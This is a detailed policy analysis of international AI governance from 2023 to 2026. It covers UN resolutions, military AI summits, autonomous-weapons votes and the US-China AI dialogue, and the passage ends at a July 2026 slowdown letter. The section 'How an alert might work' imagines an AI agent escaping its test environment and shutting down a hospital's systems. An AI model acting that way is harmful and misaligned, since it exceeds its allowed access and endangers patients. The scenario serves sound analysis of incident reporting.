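The hosts of the AI summits chose their guests, and in Seoul they left China out of the leaders' session. All 193 member states have a seat at the United Nations by right, which is why China likes to discuss AI there. The Trump administration wants the UN to have no authority over AI.

A majority of UN members can tell the great powers what it wants from them on AI but cannot make them do it. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on AI are not binding. The Security Council can issue orders that every member must obey, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Talks under the UN's convention on conventional weapons can produce a treaty, but only if every party agrees to the text.

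### Two resolutions and a scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States wrote it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asked states not to use systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus.

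Washington and Beijing had backed each other's resolutions within four months, a rare case of agreement between them on AI. They gave up little by doing so, since both resolutions left out military AI, set no limits on models and assigned no one to check what states did. The Chinese text also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing could quote against American export controls.

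In September 2024 the member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and in August 2025 the Assembly set their terms, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and represent only themselves. They review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but may not recommend policies, and their mandate does not cover military uses. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, says more than 2,600 people applied to join the panel.

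The American position had changed by the time the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. American scientists still sit on it, since members do not speak for their governments.

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. In its preliminary report, which took three months, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also told governments that they might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The International AI Safety Report covers the same subject, but its advisory panel has nominees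 from 29 governments, while 117 governments approved the UN panel. The United States now supports neither project.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that it drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global governance mechanism and proposed a pledge on child safety. He also noted that the dialogue dealt only with civilian AI, although "the same models and chips have moved into the battlefield".

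The meeting produced no concrete commitments from governments. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the result as a call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027.

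In the consultations beforehand, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Most groups put safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. That preference helps explain why the summit texts from Paris and New Delhi dealt much more with access than with danger. A country with no frontier developer can do little to stop one in California or Hangzhou from losing control of an AI system, but it can ask for data centres and training.

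### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

France used the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders to convene a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. Speakers at the 2026 meeting included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio. A European diplomat told The Straits Times (*AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*) that the main purpose was to draw attention to the risk of losing control of AI. The diplomat also said that algorithms reacting to each other might one day start a war.

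Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists what he asked for:

1. agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
2. common standards for testing models;
3. stronger systems for evaluation and verification;
4. international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

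The first item would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons, whatever tools their makers use, but it has no inspectors. The third item would be more useful but is harder to get.

Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He reminded the council that rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Bengio described AI as a threat "that none of its members would choose, that none can contain alone". This resembles the alien threat in Reagan's and Gates's comparisons, but some members of the council are choosing to build advanced AI.

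The day before the council met, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, and that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, told the council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." The remark is a fair criticism of many diplomats, but it would be an odd one to make of a council that was listening to the people who build the models. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Kratsios thought the UN should help countries share good practice and develop their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.

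News reports of the meeting mention no vote or joint statement. Two days later Washington announced an incident channel with Beijing, which resembles the fourth item on Amodei's list. The two governments had negotiated it directly, without the UN.

### The military summits at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The civilian summits and the UN dialogue all left out military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate summit series for it, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which has produced only non-binding texts.

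About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the first military AI summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. The signatories stressed that people remain responsible for what military AI does and encouraged one another to adopt national policies. Critics complained that the text did not address drones that choose their own targets or the danger of escalation. The Chinese delegate, Tan Jian, warned against seeking military "hegemony" through AI and wanted countries to work through the UN. The United States also launched its own declaration on military AI at the summit. Dozens of countries later joined it, but China did not.

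The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 countries endorsed its "blueprint for action". The blueprint was more specific, saying that people should keep control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, and that states should stop terrorists from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The United States endorsed it. China attended but did not endorse it, and gave no clear reason. The nuclear provision was probably not the reason, because two months later Xi Jinping agreed to much the same point in a joint statement with Joe Biden.

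At the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. They included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China declined, and Russia did not endorse it either. The document's 20 principles included clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more explicit policies, even in a non-binding document. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries pressed on.

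The REAIM texts became more detailed and lost almost half their supporters, while the civilian summits' texts became less detailed and gained supporters. Trump's return to office explains the American refusal to endorse the A Coruña text better than its wording does, but it cannot explain China's refusal in Seoul, when Biden was still president.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether an army follows principles like these. A government can publish a policy on human responsibility, but other governments will not see the targeting software or the orders that go with it.

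### The votes on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The General Assembly has passed a resolution on them every year since 2023, always by a huge majority. It has used these resolutions to express concern, ask for further talks and, most recently, look forward to negotiations.

| Text | States in favour | United States | China | Russia |
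|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | Against | Abstained | Against |
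| REAIM principles, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia has opposed every one of these resolutions, arguing that the existing laws of war are enough. China has abstained each time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the countries that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. China says it supports a ban, but it has defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would hardly restrict anyone, since few generals would want such weapons. Its 2018 proposal covered only weapons that met all of five conditions, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could expand their own abilities by learning.

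The United States changed sides in 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists it among six opponents of the resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea, Belarus, Israel and Burundi. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 and arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. Washington had supported a similar text a year earlier. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, quotes the American delegation, which feared a first step towards "centralised control over a critical technology" and called deciding the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Informal talks would not create such control, so the objection must be to what they might lead to.

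A third resolution that day demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presumably they were willing to announce this policy themselves but did not want the Assembly to demand it.

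Only a treaty would bind these countries, and talks on one have moved slowly. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the convention's members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards negotiating rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that negotiations begin.

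They failed to get that in November, when a week of meetings in Geneva ended after four in the morning. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several sessions to be cancelled. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries favoured regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, called this a concrete result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Both are right, but two more years is a long time in this field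 when armies are already using AI to find targets.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

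Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the purpose of the organisation (WAICO) as promoting international cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and 12 Asian members. Neither report names the United States or any EU member. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is independent of the UN.

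Supporters of China's proposed organisation see it as a public good. Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel, told the Global Dialogue that developing countries lack the means to assess models, audit their security and set standards. He argued that open-source AI lets them adapt the technology to local needs and that China was helping them through the UN (王 and 陈, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Governments' own submissions to the dialogue showed that there is demand for such help, but few Western governments have offered to meet it except through sales.

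Sceptics see the organisation as a bid for influence, because China proposed and hosts it and several founders have poor relations with Washington. A member that trains its engineers on Chinese models and adopts Chinese standards will probably buy Chinese systems later, and may vote with Beijing when the UN discusses AI. The timing supports this view, since Li made his proposal three days after the Trump administration published a plan to export American AI and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Brookings titled its 2026 paper on the summits *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

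The two readings are compatible. The Soviet Union gained prestige from its smallpox vaccine, and the vaccine still worked. Indonesia and Brazil also have good relations with many Western countries and did not need to join out of loyalty to China. WAICO's conduct will be better evidence than its charter. If it helps members test Chinese models as strictly as American ones and publishes the results, sceptics will have less to criticise. So far it has a founding agreement and a seat, and the published accounts of the agreement mention no power to inspect a developer or limit a model. It also has only 29 members, far short of worldwide membership.

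### Large forums or small ones

The best argument for including every state is that the results will affect all of them. The UN argues for the Global Dialogue on the grounds that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Governments also have less reason to enforce a limit they had no part in writing.

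Supporters of small forums reply that 193 countries are too many to agree on anything difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that agreement among all the members was "almost impossible". Two countries build nearly all the frontier models, so the other 191 add delay but little ability to reduce the danger. A consensus rule also lets the least willing country decide how strong the text will be, as Russia demonstrated in November.

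But small forums have not done much better. REAIM was smaller than the UN and asked for nothing binding, yet it lost the support of both leading powers. The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in general, but it signed the New Delhi text, which had the backing of 90 countries and set no limits. China praises the UN but still abstains on autonomous weapons. Both governments seem to care less about how many countries take part than about whether the text might restrict their own forces or companies.

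Small groups also have trouble with legitimacy, even inside the UN system. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission on AI with about 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Its job is to expand access and build trust, not to regulate. Stokel-Walker reports on an open letter criticising the commission for including no academics or civil society groups. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people.

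Baerbock suggested a middle course, in which willing countries act first and others join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came about in roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result by 95 votes to 4. Nearly every country has since joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

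A deal on AI could follow the same order, but the countries outside the first talks would need something in return. Many of them rely on open-weight models because they cannot train their own. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop publishing the most capable weights, those countries would bear much of the burden of a limit they had not negotiated. They would probably ask for cheap access to closed models before they helped to enforce it.

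## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023, and AI has come up each time. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. A promise that appears in both readouts is good evidence of an agreement, much stronger than a promise that one official mentions on television afterwards.

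### One round in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House wrote in its readout that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. Beijing's readout listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI as something to set up, but gave no purpose for it. A few days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two men would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither readout contained such a pledge.

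The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024 Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American delegation to Geneva. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one, which included officials from the science and industry ministries.

The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments manage the risks of advanced models, and they complained about China's misuse of AI. They had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls anyway and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. On the same day, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods.

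Neither government has said why no second round followed. Beijing regarded the export controls as a large part of the problem, but Washington refused to discuss them. The delegations were also poorly matched, because the leading Americans worked on technology and Yang was a diplomat with a much wider brief. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still discussed AI safety in Beijing that August, but Biden had by then left the presidential race. Chinese officials presumably saw little point in bargaining over details with an administration that would leave office in January.

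### The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons

Xi and Biden reached a further agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump's election. Both governments published the same commitment that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise that the Western nuclear powers had made in 2022. China had refused to talk about nuclear arms since July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so Xi's agreement to say anything on the subject was notable.

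The Lima commitment covers the decision to launch but not the information that leads to it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning, and who chooses from options ranked by another system, still formally makes the decision. Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983 was to judge whether a warning was real, and the commitment would allow a government to give that job to software.

Outsiders cannot verify the promise, because neither government would show the other how it launches its missiles. The promise may still be credible, since leaders rarely want to give anyone else the authority to launch them, let alone a machine.

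### From Busan to Beijing

Trump first met Xi in his second term on 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, where they agreed on a truce in their trade war. In September, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China had responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Under the truce, both sides shelved these measures.

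AI was a minor subject in Busan. In the Chinese readout, Xi named it as one of several fields where the two countries could cooperate. The White House fact sheet covered tariffs, minerals, farm goods and fentanyl. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

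After the visit, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve. Two months later the talks still had no date, although the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials hoped to hold them before Xi's visit to Washington.

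According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI. This explanation is flattering to China and hard to reconcile with the evidence, since American models were still months ahead. The two presidents had also agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so Washington had no need to ask for one in July.

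### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The talks began on 20 September 2026 in Manhattan, during a round of trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, and the negotiators left chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

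Putting AI under the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, they meet often, and each can speak for his president. But neither runs a body that tests models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, who has been at odds with Bessent over chips. The arrangement also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut, or to cancel safety talks over a trade dispute.

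Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and the White House released the results late on the last evening. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) contains the same two items and the same month, but calls the technology artificial intelligence. This result is firmer than most because the two governments agree on the substance.

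Washington and Beijing disagree about the name, although the White House said they had agreed on that too. Stan (2026) also reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had settled on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But on 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and stressed the United Nations' central role, Xinhua reported.

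The difference could matter if anyone has to interpret the agreement. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that its model was not a superintelligence. This is unlikely to be a problem while Trump is president, because his administration uses the word for AI in general, but his successor may not use it that way.

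In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanges on testing would do more than exchanges on human control to prepare for a stronger agreement.

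Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed account after speaking to people close to the talks. It suggested an agenda for November, reported in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Finally, they would involve more countries. A member of the Chinese negotiating team told the outlet that the specifics had to wait because time had been very short in September.

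This is a good list of what the September agreement lacks, though it is not an official agenda. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what a warning should contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also omit who would staff the channel and what happens after an alert.

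### How an alert might work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a Friday evening in Washington, which is Saturday morning in Chengdu. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into a Chengdu hospital and shuts down the computers that hold patient records and laboratory results.

The hospital's staff notice the shutdown first, but it looks to them like ordinary ransomware. The company may not notice for days, as in the Hugging Face case. Until someone connects the two events, neither government has anything to report through the channel. American law offers limited help. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the report goes to the state or another suitable authority, not to Beijing. Jerry McNerney, a California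 state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China before Washington did.

Once the company has told the US government, an official has to decide whether an attack on one hospital is serious enough to warrant a warning. If the threshold is a death, the warning may arrive too late to prevent one. If the threshold is very low, reports of routine computer crime would fill the channel, since criminals often attack hospitals and increasingly use AI to do it. Bessent has talked about serious incidents involving a country's own models, which covers this case but is unclear for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country had attacked the hospital with a copy of a Chinese model, Beijing might not know about the attack, and the model's developer could not switch the copy off.

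Someone then has to send the message, and someone in Beijing has to read it, even at a weekend, and know which hospital to call. A formal line does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The most useful part of the warning would be how the agent got in, because the hospital could then close the gap and others could check for it. The Americans would also be most reluctant to share this part, because the same flaw may exist in American hospitals and American spies may be using it. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese hackers benefit from these reports.

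Beijing must also decide whether the message is an honest warning or a cover story for an attack by the American government. An early and detailed warning is more credible, because it gives away information that a real attacker would want to hide. The channel could do the most good by getting such a warning to Beijing before Chinese investigators trace the break-in to an American address. Otherwise, they may conclude that the break-in was deliberate and recommend retaliation.

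Washington's next obligations to China are undefined. They might include stopping the agent, keeping the logs, letting Chinese experts examine them or paying for the damage. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would be a better model for the channel than the Cold War "red telephone", to which Berkowitz notes some people compare it. The agreement required each country to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The country whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. The AI channel so far has no public equivalent of this threshold, deadline and duty to act.

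### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were friendly, with some hand-holding and a brief hug. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump told a press conference the next day that he and Xi would create certain joint guardrails, TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported. The two governments had yet to write these rules. At the same press conference he announced that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, then admitted that he had not discussed this with his advisers, so his exact words deserve little weight. In September he had been reluctant to add any new guardrails. On the day he met Xi, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United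 States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is consistent with a bilateral deal but not a worldwide one.

Bessent gave a more specific account on American television, but he described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The first rule would be far stricter. Many warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, shoot at incoming missiles without human approval, because a person would react too slowly. Only the first rule would ban that mode. Bessent probably meant the second, since Pentagon policy has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is also looser than the first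 rule.

The Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Human control could mean control over weapons, but it could equally mean preventing a company from losing control of its agents. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* draws this distinction and raises the question of what Bessent's rule would require, since a commander might approve a whole operation or each strike in it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

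The White House had not released a readout when CNA published its analysis that week, so there was no American text to compare with the Chinese one. Bessent's and Xi's accounts overlap only on the principle that people should stay in control. The Lima rule covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments wrote it down. Bessent's version would cover far more if it held, because most military uses of AI do not involve nuclear weapons.

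The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for almost 90 minutes. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists reducing nuclear risks, but not AI, among the subjects of their joint statement.

### The missing November round

The dialogue was due to meet again in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams were working out the agenda and the list of participants. No other report seems to give that date. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as upcoming and suggested that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

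By 4 December neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or been delayed. That suggests a delay, since China's commerce ministry described the September talks within four days and both governments described the Geneva round almost immediately. The two sides could also have met quietly. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, had told CNA that talks on AI safety were probably less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China illegally. She said Chinese officials could see the American government fighting over its response, and "they don't really know who they can talk to".

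Other talks went ahead, so a general breakdown in talks cannot explain a delay. American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Korea Times reported that their armed forces held meetings that month on crisis communications and dangerous encounters at sea, and have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress on the memorandum has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

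Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. They could announce a new date for the dialogue or the rules for the incident channel there. If they do neither, the talks under Trump will start to resemble those under Biden, when the presidents agreed to talk and their officials met once.

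| | Woodside dialogue, 2023 | Lima commitment, 2024 | Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | Biden and Xi, in both readouts | Biden and Xi, in both readouts | Trump and Xi, in both governments' accounts | Trump and Xi, but the military part only by Bessent's account |
| What did they promise? | To hold talks on AI | To keep people in control of nuclear use | To meet again by November and warn each other of incidents | To keep AI under human control, including in major military operations |
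| What could anyone check? | Whether they met | Nothing from outside | Whether they met, but not whether either withheld a warning | Nothing until they define the terms |
| What did they do afterwards? | Met once, in Geneva | Announced no procedure for carrying it out | Announced no further round by 4 December | Published no joint rules |

### Tariffs, chips and Congress

The trade truce keeps the two sides talking about AI, but their meetings may end if it lapses. It has been extended to 10 January 2027, and Guo told CNA that the extension would not have happened if the two governments had stopped talking. The truce gives both a reason to avoid a quarrel, which helps the AI talks because Bessent and He handle AI along with trade and other issues. Even modest trade deals have been difficult. Trump and Xi want each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, but their officials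 had still not finalised this by mid-November.

Washington has tried to keep chips separate from safety, as it did in Geneva. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and they have ordered few of them. Bessent takes this as a sign that China is building its own chip supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Trump suggested in November that he might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. The United States would give up little by selling them then, so the offer would be worth little to China in a bargain over safety.

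On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

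The export controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). They have also given Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If these efforts succeed, Washington will have less to offer or withhold in later negotiations.

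Each government can defend its position on chips on safety grounds. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A promise to cooperate on risk looks less sincere to Beijing when it comes from the officials who enforce the chip controls. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained, among other things, that the US Treasury, Bessent's department, had imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

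The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new curbs, and neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. Xi said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before he travelled, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Both leaders were evidently willing to set the dispute aside for a day. Their officials will find that harder in a dialogue about testing advanced models, because access to chips determines who can train them.

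The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which weakens Trump's ability to deliver what he promises. He can run a dialogue or an incident channel without a vote in Congress, but a formal treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. Congress can also pass its own chip controls. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably see such controls as "a pretty big red line". Trump could veto the bill, but two thirds of each chamber could override him.

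William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation from both sides once the new Congress meets in January, the month the truce expires. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, was more hopeful. He told Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Both may be right, since Trump could stay friendly with Xi while Congress makes a deal harder.

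On 4 December Guo Jiakun accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". According to A News, Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. The controls would give Beijing something new to bargain with, but they could also keep dangerous tools from criminals abroad, which Washington wants too.

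## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development jointly, and the case against them

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development jointly came mostly from people who build the technology, though Bill Gates also suggested a joint limit. Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has offered to slow down. American opponents thought a slowdown would let China win, and Chinese officials suspected it was meant to stop China from catching up.

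### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it within two days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories.

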